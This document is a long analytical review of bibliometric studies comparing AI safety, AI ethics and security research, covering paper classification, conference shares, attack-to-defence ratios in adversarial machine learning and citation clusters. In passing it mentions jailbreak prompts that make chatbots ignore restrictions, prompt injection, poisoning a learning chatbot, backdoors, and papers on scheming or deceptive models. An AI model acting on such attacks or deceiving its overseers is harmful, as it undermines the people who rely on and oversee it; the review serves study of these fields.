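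Roytburg and Miller's filter also tended to exclude security research, because its instructions to the language model used a paper on making a system "safe" from traditional cybersecurity threats as an example of what to reject. The security papers that passed could be classed as either safety or ethics, since "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" (hiding instructions in text that a model will read) are safety keywords and "data privacy" is an ethics keyword. A security researcher who published on prompt injection one year and on leaks of training data the next could therefore count as a mixed author, and appear to connect safety with ethics without having worked with anyone in either community. Measuring the distance between safety and security in the same way would require adding the security conferences and giving security its own label.

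## Where safety and ethics papers are published

Safety and ethics researchers who seldom write together may still publish in the same places. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) examined 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers to 6.4% and overtook ethics papers in 2025. The rise was mostly at general conferences where ethics researchers also publish. How steep it looks depends a good deal on the definition of safety, and Silva and Oduro's is much narrower than Roytburg and Miller's.

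### Classifying papers by subject

The four general conferences from the co-authorship study supplied 76.5% of the papers. Another 21.1% came from three language-processing conferences (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL), and 2.5% came from three conferences on ethics and society (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO). The corpus includes the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, which came out too late for the earlier study. It does not include security conferences, SaTML, workshops or the special tracks for datasets and benchmarks.

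Silva and Oduro used a language model from the start, because keywords are ambiguous. "Alignment" can mean lining up two images, and "bias" is also a term in statistics. The model sorted papers into four classes based on their titles and abstracts. Ethics has roughly its usual meaning, but safety covers only work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A third class, reliability and explainability, covers work on making narrower or already deployed models robust and explaining their decisions. The fourth, general machine learning, covers everything else.

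In the first stage, the model kept any paper it could not clearly rule out, which left 8,374 candidates. In the second, it used a longer prompt with worked borderline cases to assess how central the ethics or safety concern was, and Silva and Oduro dropped papers in which the concern was minor. This left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

To check the labels, the researchers had a second model, Gemma 4, repeat both stages on samples. In the first stage, the two models agreed on 98% of decisions to keep or drop a paper, with a kappa of 0.89. In the second stage they agreed on 85%, but kappa was only 0.46. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they did here. Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by this, was 0.79. One of the two researchers then judged each of 131 labels on which the models disagreed, and sided with the original model on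 96. They sided with it least often in the first stage, on only 12 of 30 labels. In the other 18 cases, it had kept papers it should have dropped, which the second stage is meant to remove.

These checks show that different models apply the definitions in much the same way. They are weaker evidence of accuracy, because both models worked from the same prompts and nobody checked the papers they agreed on.

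### Safety overtakes ethics

Silva and Oduro counted 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of all papers), 160 in 2023 (1.5%), 580 in 2024 (4.0%) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The shares are more informative than the counts because the conferences nearly tripled in size over the six years. Ethics grew from 318 papers to 1,213, but its share stayed between about 5% and 7%.

In 2025 there were 69 more safety papers than ethics papers overall, a small lead given how often the models' classifications differed in the second stage. The lead is much larger at the seven general and language conferences (1,255 papers to 836), and classification errors are unlikely to account for it.

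Safety papers are about as common at the three ethics conferences, where they make up 3.7% of papers, as at the other seven conferences, where they make up 3.1%. The seven published 97.1% of all safety papers, and the ethics conferences published only 63, but the seven also published 97.5% of the whole corpus. The 97.1% is therefore weak evidence that safety researchers avoid the ethics conferences, though one might have expected more safety research at a conference called AI, Ethics, and Society.

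Ethics papers also appear mostly at the general and language conferences (65.8%), and the share at the specialised ethics conferences fell from 40% in 2020–22 to 32% in 2023–25. Judged by venue alone, the two fields are less separate than their co-authorships suggest. But almost half of the ethics research that a safety researcher would come across at NeurIPS or ICML concerns privacy. FAccT and AIES also publish work on governance, accountability and the participation of affected people, which machine learning conferences rarely accept.

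### How the definition changes the map

In an appendix, Silva and Oduro compare their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller. They found 4,317 papers that appear in both studies and sorted them by the label each had received in the earlier one:

| Label in the earlier study | Papers | Now ethics | Now safety | Now reliability | Now general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
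| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

The studies mostly agree on which papers are about ethics, but only 27.3% of the earlier study's safety papers count as safety under the newer study's definition. Silva and Oduro attribute this to the broader scope used by Roytburg and Miller, who included robustness, formal verification and all research on explaining models. The newer study classifies most of that work as reliability.

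Scope explains the 31.0% under reliability well, but it less convincingly explains the 32.1% that Silva and Oduro placed in general machine learning, a class for papers with no safety, ethics or reliability focus. They give the example of conservative reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error while avoiding actions it has little data on. This could count as safety research, since *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the safety literature, treats safe reinforcement learning as one of the field's main themes. But some of the disagreement is probably error, because the earlier study's filter accepted nearly every ICLR paper that contained a keyword.

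About 63% of the matched safety papers are neither safety nor ethics by Silva and Oduro's definition, so the co-authorship homophily of 83.1% describes the distance between ethics researchers and a broad population that includes many people who work on robustness or reinforcement learning. Researchers who study misaligned or dangerous models could be more or less isolated from ethics researchers than that figure suggests. Rerunning the network analysis with the newer labels would answer this question.

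The growth of safety also looks much smaller under a broader definition. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of AI, counts papers by keyword at six of the same conferences and treats security and safety as one subject. That subject grew from 168 papers in 2020 to 641 in 2025 and is now larger than fairness and bias, which has 462. As a share of the papers that Silva and Oduro collected from the six conferences, it rose from about 3% to 4%, whereas safety in their own study rose thirteenfold. This is probably because the keywords also match older work on robustness and attacks, which was already common in 2020. If so, most of the rapid growth would be in research on language models.

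In 2025 the keyword count recognised only 67% of FAccT papers and 55% of AIES papers as being about responsible AI, although both conferences are devoted to that subject. Stanford HAI also reports that responsible AI has stayed near 8% of papers at the general conferences since 2019, whereas in Silva and Oduro's corpus safety and ethics together rose from about 5% to 12%. The Stanford HAI share may have stayed stable because newer topics replaced older ones, or because the keywords missed newer vocabulary. The count also combines safety with security, so it cannot show any separation between them.

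### What the safety papers study

Interpretability, the study of how a model's inner workings produce its answers, is the largest subject among the 2,182 safety papers, with 761. Red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find where it fails, has 422, and alignment training has 398. These three subjects make up 72% of the total. Adversarial robustness adds 127 papers, safeguards 124, and scalable oversight 113.

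Red-teaming and adversarial robustness together account for 549 papers, about a quarter of the total. Both are also security subjects, and the true overlap with security is probably larger, because Silva and Oduro's rules for borderline cases spread security topics across their classes. They class attacks on image classifiers as reliability but attacks on language models as safety. An attack and the defence against it can also end up in different fields, since extracting private training data from a language model counts as safety, while training a model to protect private data counts as ethics.

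As the safety papers grew in number, their topics also moved closer to security. In 2020, more than half of the 34 papers were about understanding models, through interpretability and related work, and six were about the abstract theory of rational agents. By 2025, the share about understanding models had fallen to 32.5%, the theory of agents had almost vanished, and 60% of papers were about attacking, testing or constraining models. This is evidence that safety and security research share a subject, but the data don't include security conferences, so they can't show whether the two fields share a community.

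Very few of the safety papers deal directly with the catastrophes the field is known for trying to prevent. Silva and Oduro found 14 on models that scheme or deceive, 11 on testing for dangerous capabilities, two on controlling models that might be misaligned and one on biological risk. They were surprised that the total was only 28 papers in six years, or 1.3% of safety research.

Much safety research, including work on catastrophe, comes out only as preprints or blog posts, as *AI safety* (2020), a quantitative survey of the field, already noted. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) searched arXiv, a preprint server, and the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for the companies' safety research. They found 80 relevant papers from January 2022 to July 2024. Nine assessed dangerous capabilities, three studied whether models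 seek power, and none was about controlling untrusted models. The first two groups made up 15% of the total. Delaney and colleagues could not count research the companies did not publish, which may include some of the most sensitive tests.

More recent work outside the proceedings is easier to find. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists 34 papers on evaluating what models can do, 13 on how well they act without supervision, and six on weapons of mass destruction. The reviewers say in their LessWrong post that they went through every alignment paper on arXiv and every post on the Alignment Forum. They spent only about two hours on each topic, their categories are looser than Silva and Oduro's, and some of the papers may since have reached a conference. Still, they found six papers on weapons of mass destruction in one annual review, while Silva and Oduro found one on biological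 risk in six years of proceedings. Leaving out the benchmark tracks probably lowered the conference figure further, since tests for dangerous capabilities are often benchmarks. The 1.3% is therefore useful for describing what these conferences publish, but it is a poor estimate of how much safety research concerns catastrophe.

### Models and people as evidence

Silva and Oduro also recorded the methods and evidence that each abstract mentions. A paper can use several, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

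| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Systems in actual use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

The typical paper in either field runs a model and computes a score. Ethics papers are about nine times as likely as safety papers to study people and twelve times as likely to use an audit. But only about one ethics paper in ten studies people, and more than two-thirds rely on automated metrics.

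The table pools all ten conferences, so some of the difference between the two fields may come from the ethics conferences, which publish a third of the ethics papers and hardly any of the safety papers. Comparing the fields within NeurIPS alone would be fairer. Abstracts also omit some of what a study did. A safety researcher who asked 20 people to rate a model's answers as a secondary check might not mention it in the abstract, whereas someone who interviewed 20 job applicants about a hiring program certainly would.

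Omitting company research matters less here than it did for catastrophic risk. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) studied 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. They also collected papers from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI, because their main database had none from Anthropic. Company research concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Using two language models, Strauss and colleagues estimated that between 15% and 35% of testing papers dealt substantively with systems already in use, with similar shares for companies and universities. So even with the companies' output included, this research is mostly about models in the laboratory. They also found that work on ethics and bias had faded at the companies and continued almost entirely at universities, so the two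 fields also differ in where the research is done.

Silva and Oduro report an even wider gap in mentions of harm to people or social groups, which appear in 11.3% of safety abstracts and 77.8% of ethics abstracts. Part of this gap follows from the coding rules, which did not count mentions of catastrophic risk or general references to "harmful content" as harm to people. A paper about stopping a model from helping with a chemical weapon could therefore be coded as mentioning no harm to people. Ethics papers, by contrast, were in the corpus because they were about harm to people.

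### Whose harm counts as a safety problem

Silva and Oduro use their counts to support a larger argument, which starts from the work of the theorist Sylvia Wynter. In a 2003 essay, Wynter argued that the modern West mistakes one kind of human being, the white middle-class man, for humanity itself. She called this figure Man. Western thought contrasted him with people it deemed subhuman, above all Black and Indigenous people, and used the contrast to justify slavery and colonialism. Wynter says Man is "overrepresented" when people treat his well-being as everyone's.

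Silva and Oduro think that AI safety makes the same substitution. Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out which dangers oblige a company to act, mainly weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most set no threshold for racial discrimination, however widespread, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's do cover discriminatory outcomes. Silva and Oduro conclude that the field counts harm as catastrophe when it would reach Man, but treats harm to Black people as bias and leaves it to another field. They reject the defence that catastrophes are simply worse, because racism against Black people has shaped who lives and who dies for centuries and is, in their view, already catastrophic. They also draw on Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace the safety movement's idea of intelligence to eugenics.

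They derived three expectations from this argument and stated what would contradict each one. If they were right, research on racial harm would not appear in the venues that publish safety research. Safety papers would rarely use the kinds of evidence that have exposed such harm. Researchers would also describe racial harm as bias even when a safety measure had caused it.

The counts met all three. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. Of the 254 papers in either field that focus on race, three describe the harm in safety terms. Only one of those three names Black communities. It draws on the history of road safety and appeared at FAccT. Papers on safeguards that work badly for speakers of African American English describe this as an ethics problem.

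Some of this result comes from how safety is defined. Silva and Oduro classify papers on social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treats bias mainly as a safety problem, and they acknowledge that the result is "partly true by construction". They therefore rely on three measures they regard as independent of the labels: how often safety papers mention race, what vocabulary researchers use for racial harm, and where papers on race appear. The first is not independent, since the definition determines which papers count as safety papers. The second is better, though the model that coded the vocabulary had access to each paper's class.

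The third measure is the strongest. The three ethics conferences published 55% of the 254 papers that focus on race, compared with about 34% of ethics papers in general. The language conferences published another 85, a larger share than they have of the whole corpus. The four machine learning conferences published only 30, although they supplied more than three-quarters of the corpus.

It is harder to tell whether Wynter's theory explains the pattern. Most safety abstracts mention no group of people, so the absence of Black communities may reflect a general habit of writing about models. Counting how often safety papers name women, children or religious minorities would help test this. Silva and Oduro could answer that writing about humanity without naming anyone is exactly the habit Wynter describes, but then the counts would fit both explanations. Safety researchers would probably say that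 they draw the line by scale, because extinction would kill everyone. Conference papers are poor evidence for testing that claim too, because so few of them are about extinction or anything close to it. The developers' frameworks are more direct evidence, because they list the harms that require a company to act, and most of them leave out racial discrimination.

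## Adversarial machine learning between two sets of conferences

Neither the co-authorship study nor the conference counts covered the main security conferences. They therefore missed some of the research on adversarial machine learning, which appears at both security and machine learning conferences. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), which reviews attacks on models that work with tables of data, covers 14 papers from cybersecurity venues and 14 from AI and machine learning venues, more than from any other field.

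There is good evidence that attack papers outnumber defence papers by two or three to one at the security conferences, but much weaker evidence that machine learning conferences are more balanced. Nobody seems to have measured how many authors or citations the security conferences share with AI safety.

### Why the subject has two homes

Security researchers came to adversarial machine learning through spam and malware, deep learning researchers came to it through images, and the two groups still want to know different things. A security researcher sees the model as one part of a system that an attacker wants to get past. A machine learning researcher may be just as interested in what an adversarial example reveals about the model. Studying such examples can make models more robust even if nobody attacks them, as Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues note in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*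 (2022).

Two attacks from their review of security papers show how much these views can differ, because a benchmark that counts a model's wrong answers would record no error in either case. In one, the attacker prepares a picture that turns into a different picture when the system processes it for the model. The attack succeeds even though the model labels the new picture correctly. In the other, a self-driving car stops for a "phantom", a flat human figure, because its makers tuned it to give priority to human silhouettes.

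The vocabulary differs too. In machine learning research, "evasion" means causing a wrong answer after training, while in security it means getting past a detector by any method. Someone who poisons a filter's training data so that it lets their malware through has evaded the filter in the second sense but not the first. Even security papers use some terms inconsistently. Apruzzese and colleagues found one paper in which a white-box attacker has the training data and another in which it does not. A third called nearly the same attacker grey-box.

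### Attacks and defences at each kind of conference

In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) counted the attack and defence papers cited in 16 systematization-of-knowledge (SoK) papers. SoK papers are surveys, common at security conferences, that organise an area's existing results. Zhang labelled a paper as an attack if it mainly demonstrated or improved a way to exploit a weakness, and as a defence if it mainly prevented, detected or limited such attacks. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attack papers per defence paper.

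The ratio is 2.10 among papers from security venues (189 attacks and 90 defences) and 1.12 among papers from AI venues (332 and 297). Individual conferences differ more:

| Conference | Field | Attacks per defence |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | Security | 3.00 |
| NDSS | Security | 2.33 |
| ACM CCS | Security | 1.95 |
| ICLR | Machine learning | 0.95 |
| ICML | Machine learning | 0.84 |
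| NeurIPS | Machine learning | 0.82 |
| AAAI | AI in general | 0.71 |
| CVPR | Computer vision | 4.64 |
| ICCV | Computer vision | 10.00 |
| ECCV | Computer vision | 17.00 |

Zhang thinks that security conferences favour attacks because of what their reviewers reward. An attack paper needs only one convincing example of a system failing, while a defence paper has to show that a method holds up across many models and datasets, against attackers who know about it and adapt, without making the model much worse at its task. Defences can also cost more to develop. For example, researchers can copy a neural network by using fairly ordinary laboratory equipment to measure physical signals from the chip it runs on, but preventing this may require new hardware. Companies also have little incentive to publish the protections they use, so the literature may contain fewer defences than exist in practice.

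These reasons could explain why attack papers outnumber defence papers everywhere, but not why NeurIPS differs from USENIX Security. One plausible reason for the difference is that machine learning reviewers are used to papers that raise a benchmark score or prove a mathematical guarantee, as many defence papers do. The vision conferences don't fit this explanation, because they also value benchmark scores but have the most lopsided ratios of attack to defence papers. Zhang suggests that in computer vision, attacks became the usual way to expose a model's weaknesses, while defences struggled to gain lasting credibility.

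### How much the ratios depend on the surveys

Zhang's sample shows the field as security surveys present it. The SoK papers all come from security venues or SaTML, so a NeurIPS paper is in the sample only if one of these surveys cited it. Zhang acknowledges that citations in surveys do not directly measure a field's output.

A survey's ratio of attacks to defences also depends largely on its topic. A 2022 survey of membership inference (working out whether a person's record was in the training data) covers 64 attacks and 35 defences, while a 2023 survey of defences against it covers 17 attacks and 54 defences. Both are among the additional surveys that Zhang used to broaden the sample. The average ratio in these additional surveys is 2.15, but averaging ratios exaggerates the imbalance. If one survey had twice as many attacks as defences and another had half as many, their ratios of 2 and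 0.5 would average 1.25. Adding up the papers in the same surveys gives about 1.7 attacks per defence.

Two of the 16 SoK papers have an outsized effect on the overall ratio of attacks to defences cited. One surveys certified robustness, a kind of defence that comes with a proof that small changes to an input cannot alter the model's answer, and cites 162 defences and 19 attacks. The other surveys black-box attacks and cites 172 attacks and five defences. Before Zhang removed duplicates, the overall ratio was 1.40. It would have been 1.92 without the survey of certified robustness and 1.10 without the survey of black-box attacks.

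This matters most for the machine learning conferences, which publish much of the research on certified robustness. If 100 of the 162 defences came from AI venues, leaving out that survey would raise the AI ratio from 1.12 to about 1.6 or 1.7, much closer to the 2.10 for security venues. The apparent preference for defences at NeurIPS and ICML may therefore come largely from one survey. The extreme figures for the vision conferences may also come from the survey of black-box attacks, which often target image classifiers.

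Some of the labels are also debatable. Zhang counts tools that defeat face recognition as attacks, because they make a recognition system fail, but people who use them to avoid surveillance would probably call them defences. The SoK paper on this subject cites 48 attacks and 13 defences. Swapping those labels would lower the overall ratio from 1.24 to about 1.1.

The figure for security venues has better support. Apruzzese and colleagues went through the 2019–2021 proceedings of the four leading security conferences (the first four in the table) rather than relying on surveys, and found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning or defences. Of these, 72% were about attacks, or about 2.7 per defence paper, which is within the range Zhang found for the same conferences.

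Neither Zhang nor Apruzzese and colleagues made a similar count for the machine learning conferences. *Landseer* (2026), a study of machine learning defences, drew 28 of its 54 works from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR and only seven from the four security conferences. The machine learning conferences are therefore a good place to start looking for defences. But they are also much larger, and the selection includes no attacks, so it cannot show whether they favour defences over attacks.

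### Does a young field need more attacks?

Attack and defence papers in Zhang's sample were roughly equal in number until about 2015. Attack papers began to outnumber defence papers around 2016, and the gap was widest in 2021. It narrowed after 2022, but Zhang attributes this to the time surveys take to write, which leaves recent papers underrepresented.

Zhang considers the objection that this imbalance is healthy. Researchers need to know how systems fail before they can protect them, and a defence built too early may guard against the wrong threat. Attack research can also show that a danger is smaller than people thought, as a survey of attacks did for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. Zhang replies that if the field's youth explained the gap, it should have narrowed as the field matured, but it widened.

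That reply is weaker than it looks, because Zhang measures the gap as the difference between the number of attack papers and the number of defence papers. If a field publishes 60 attack papers and 40 defence papers one year, then 120 and 80 a few years later, the gap doubles from 20 to 40 even though attacks are still 60% of the total. The yearly ratio of attack papers to defence papers would be a better test.

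Zhang's argument is stronger for subjects that researchers have studied longest, such as adversarial examples, membership inference and model copying. They have spent years finding and classifying these attacks, so another probably teaches them less than it once did. The objection is more convincing for new kinds of system, whose weaknesses are still largely unknown, and Zhang accepts that some areas may need more attack research.

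### What real attackers did

Apruzzese and colleagues also asked whether research on attacks resembled what attackers did. Of the 88 papers in their review, 63% experimented on images and only 5% on malware, phishing or network intrusion. 89% used only neural networks, and only 20% tested a real system. So although the subject began with spam and malware, its papers at security conferences had come to look much like machine learning papers.

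Researchers often assume that an attacker can query a model repeatedly and use its outputs to improve the attack. At Facebook, where one of the co-authors worked, a spammer first had to get past a layer that checked for automated behaviour and would block such repeated querying. A second layer checked for fake or stolen accounts, and a third for unusual activity. The models that classify images and text, the usual targets in research papers, came last. A blocked spammer usually could not tell which layer was responsible.

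The researchers then looked for adversarial examples among phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022, a security company's detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and sent them to human analysts. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The attackers had blurred the logo on 23 pages, cropped images on 20 and left out the company's name on 16. Such simple tricks had worked for decades and didn't require attackers to calculate how the model would respond.

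Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out calculated attacks. Their sample also made such attacks harder to find, because it contained only pages that had left the detector uncertain. A highly effective adversarial example would make the detector confidently accept the page, so no analyst would see it. The study shows that crude methods were common and often worked, but it can't show how rare sophisticated attacks were.

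Their third case was a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded with every page. Research papers often measure an attack's efficiency by the number of queries it makes to the model, and by that measure the winners did best, with 320. But the winning team had two people and finished on the last of the contest's 42 days. The third-placed contestant worked alone, made 608 queries and finished on day 12. The fourth-placed team made 9,982 queries, but most were automated and probably took little human effort. If working time is counted, the winning attack might well have been the most expensive for a criminal who has to earn a living.

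All of this predates the wide use of chatbots, which let anyone try one wording after another. By 2024, researchers were presenting work at ACM CCS on jailbreak prompts already circulating among users. These prompts get a chatbot to ignore its restrictions, and writing them requires no mathematics.

### Security training and concern about attacks

The divide may begin with people's backgrounds, before they submit any papers. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 12 professionals in security and machine learning. Those with a background in security were more likely to be concerned about attacks on machine learning (p = 0.017 and 0.035 for two measures of background). A background in machine learning was not statistically significantly associated with concern (p = 0.101 and 0.056).

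The difference between 0.035 and 0.056 is too small to support the contrast Kakkad and colleagues draw. Ten of the 12 people had worked with machine learning, which left only two for comparison. The researchers also recruited through a conference for women in cybersecurity and a university's alumni network, so their volunteers may have been unusually interested in security.

The survey also asked how people kept up with new threats. Most of those who kept up mentioned social media, blogs or online courses, and one read the proceedings of SaTML. Few people who build these systems seem to read the proceedings of security or machine learning conferences, so which kind of conference publishes a paper may matter little to them.

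For the academic half of the study, 15 students tried two hacking challenges. In the harder one, they fed misleading messages to a bakery's chatbot, which learned from its customers, until it could no longer recognise orders for a particular cookie. Nine of the students had previously learned about cryptography from such challenges, but only one had learned about adversarial machine learning that way. Afterwards, more of them disagreed that machine learning and security are unrelated. Ten of the 15 specialised in information security and only two in AI, so the study is little evidence of how machine learning students think. The industry and academic groups also did different things, which makes them hard to compare.

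### When machine learning entered security research

Three famous attacks on machine learning appeared at security conferences between 2015 and 2017, but the subject became a major topic there only later. *Four decades of security and privacy research* (Demir, Böttger and colleagues, 2026) used software to sort 13,134 papers published at eleven security venues between 1980 and 2023 into 100 topics. In samples checked by hand, the assigned topic fitted about 85% of papers.

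Between 2014 and 2018, the fastest-growing topics were attacks on processors, blockchains and biometric security. In 2019–2023, adversarial attacks on neural networks grew fastest, by about 10.7 papers a year, which was faster than any topic in any earlier period. Data privacy rules came second and the security of federated learning third. Zhang dates the surplus of attack papers to around 2016, so it had already begun when security conferences started publishing this work in large numbers.

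Demir and colleagues then combined several topics in machine learning security, including attacks on neural networks, attacks on language processing, membership inference and voice-controlled systems. The combined area grew from 68 papers in 2020 to 173 in 2023, or about 11% of that year's papers at the main security venues. The researchers call it the leading area of recent security research, but it leads partly because they combined its topics and counted competing topics separately. Adversarial attacks on neural networks alone had 70 papers in 2023, fewer than attacks on processors (78) or blockchains (75).

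The citation ranking *Normalized Top-100 Security Papers* suggests that this work has also been widely read. It compares each security-conference paper's citation count, as of around the start of 2025, with the average for its year. Seven of the top ten papers are about the security or privacy of machine learning, and Nicholas Carlini is an author of four of them. The ranking doesn't show who cited these papers, and many of the citations may have come from machine learning, which has a far larger literature than security.

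### The size and geography of the field

These conferences publish only a small part of the research on adversarial machine learning. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University counted 8,984 English-language articles on the subject from 2019 to 2024 with authors in China. That was 27% of the total, which implies roughly 33,000 articles worldwide. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Most of the research must therefore appear in journals, at less prominent conferences or as preprints, and the contrast between security and machine learning conferences describes only the most visible part of the field.

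| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Share of total | Growth | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8,984 | 27% | 105% | 25.9 |
| United States | 6,064 | 18% | −9% | 43.3 |
| India | 3,848 | 12% | 395% | 11.7 |
| United Kingdom | 1,405 | 4% | 23% | 35.0 |

Of the ten organisations with the most articles, nine are in China and one is in Singapore. The Chinese Academy of Sciences has the most, with 545. In Thieser and her colleague's AI safety canon, the leading organisations were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A hand-picked canon and a count of all articles are not directly comparable, but if most researchers in the two fields work in different countries, distance and language alone would reduce the number of papers they write together.

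The American decline may partly reflect a change in vocabulary. A paper on jailbreaking a chatbot is about attacking a learning system, but it may not contain the term "adversarial machine learning", so a count by subject could miss it.

### The missing measurement of safety and security

No published study appears to have measured how many authors or citations the security conferences and the AI safety literature share. Lin and colleagues compare the two fields' concepts and methods, which cannot show whether their members work together or read each other's papers. In their study of safety and ethics, Roytburg and Miller preferred co-authorship to citations because they consider citations a noisy sign of whether one community has taken up another's ideas, but even a noisy measure would be an improvement for safety and security.

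Two projects have part of the necessary data. Gustavsson (2025), in *The Alchemy of AI and Cybersecurity*, describes a collection of more than 49,000 papers from five AI conferences and five security conferences, and plans to look for signs of collaboration between disciplines. But the project is about using AI for cybersecurity tasks such as detecting malware, and the abstract reports no results. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) identifies 2,328 safety papers and the organisations and funders behind them, but seems to cover only machine learning conferences.

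Demir and colleagues may be closest to an answer. On average, the researchers in their data had publishing careers of 13 years, but their first and last papers at the eleven security venues were only two years apart. Many of them must therefore also publish elsewhere. Demir and colleagues used the researchers' wider publication records to build a network of about half a million co-authors, but they do not report how many of these work on AI safety. Security research also has few outlets for such questions. Of the four leading conferences, only USENIX Security listed research about research as a topic in its 2025 call for papers, and it dropped the topic for 2026.

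The best evidence so far is indirect. Demir and colleagues found 100 topics, none of which is AI safety or alignment. The smallest has 34 papers, so a few dozen safety papers could be scattered across these topics, but safety was not a distinct subject at security conferences by the end of 2023. That may have changed since. The highest-ranked paper in *Normalized Top-100 Security Papers* is the 2024 study of jailbreak prompts, and Silva and Oduro count attacks on language models as safety research.

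Zhang's data contain a sign of contact between security and machine learning research that Zhang does not discuss. Of the 1,162 attack and defence papers in the SoK sample, 629 came from AI venues and only 279 from security venues, so the people who write surveys for security conferences read machine learning research closely. The data don't show whether machine learning researchers read security papers as closely. Reading NeurIPS papers on adversarial examples is also not the same as reading AI safety research, and Zhang notes that the sample may not fully capture safety and alignment.

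In *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care*, a former acting technical director at Australia's signals intelligence agency, who was completing a doctorate in adversarial machine learning, calls machine learning, cybersecurity and national security "three worlds that don't naturally talk to each other". The writer had worked in both machine learning and security, but this is one person's account, and the writer was trying to recruit security professionals and so had a reason to emphasise the distance between the fields.

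Jailbreaking would be a good subject for a first direct measurement, because both communities now publish on it. Researchers could count how often people who present jailbreaks at ACM CCS and people who present them at NeurIPS write together and cite each other. If they rarely did either, a difference in subject matter could not be the reason.

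## What papers cite, mention and discuss

Researchers who never write papers together may still read each other's work, and citations are the usual evidence that they do. The citation evidence for AI safety and its neighbouring fields is old and fairly rough. A newer study gives more direct evidence by examining what safety and ethics papers say about each other's field, but it covers only those two fields. About two-thirds of its papers never refer to the other field, and fewer than one in twenty do much more than mention it. This is good evidence of a gap, although the way the researchers chose and scored the papers probably makes the gap look wider than it is.

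### How citations sort papers into groups

The Map of Science, a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts research articles from every discipline into clusters. Until late 2025, a cluster was a group of articles that cited each other unusually often.

Modularity, the measure behind the clusters, is the share of citations that stay inside the groups minus the share that would stay inside by chance. If 80% of citations stay inside and chance would account for 50%, the modularity is 0.30. The same subtraction is the numerator of Newman's coefficient for co-authors. But Roytburg and Miller assigned people to groups before they measured anything, whereas a clustering algorithm tries many groupings and keeps the one with the highest modularity. It will find clusters in almost any literature, so the existence of clusters is no evidence of a split, but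 it is useful to know which papers end up together.

The algorithm involves some randomness, so two runs can put the same article in different clusters. According to its *Documentation*, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which publishes the Map, therefore runs the algorithm five times. It discards any link between two articles that land in the same cluster fewer than three times, then runs the algorithm again on the remaining links. Finally, it dissolves every cluster with fewer than 50 articles and moves those articles to the clusters they are most strongly connected to.

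### "AI safety" and adversarial examples in different clusters

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, searched the Map for research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. In reward learning, a system works out its goal from people's behaviour or feedback, so nobody has to specify the goal exactly. A keyword search gave 42 clusters. They read the titles of 20 to 30 papers in each, narrowed the list to 13 clusters, and then checked a random sample of papers from those. They kept eight clusters in which at least 40% of the sample seemed relevant.

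| Subject | Clusters | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 79–96% |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 79–86% |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 62–81% |

The estimates for reward learning are the least certain. An appendix gives 56% for the cluster that is listed at 81% in the main text. Toner and Acharya also thought reward learning fitted awkwardly under "AI safety", because many of the papers seemed to be about making robots more responsive to their users.

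*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was in none of the eight clusters but in a ninth, made up of 1,268 papers, which the brief describes as a "grab bag" of work on the future of AI. The most-cited item there was Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, followed by *Concrete Problems*, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *Mind Children* by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Amodei and colleagues had wanted some distance from speculation about superintelligent machines, but citations grouped their paper with it.

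The robustness clusters drew on different work. Their two most-cited papers were early studies of adversarial examples, one by Szegedy and colleagues and the other by Goodfellow and colleagues. The largest cluster, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples. Another, with 967, covered adversarial examples, poisoning and backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), along with some uses of AI in cybersecurity. The smallest, with 781, was mostly about testing and verifying learning systems.

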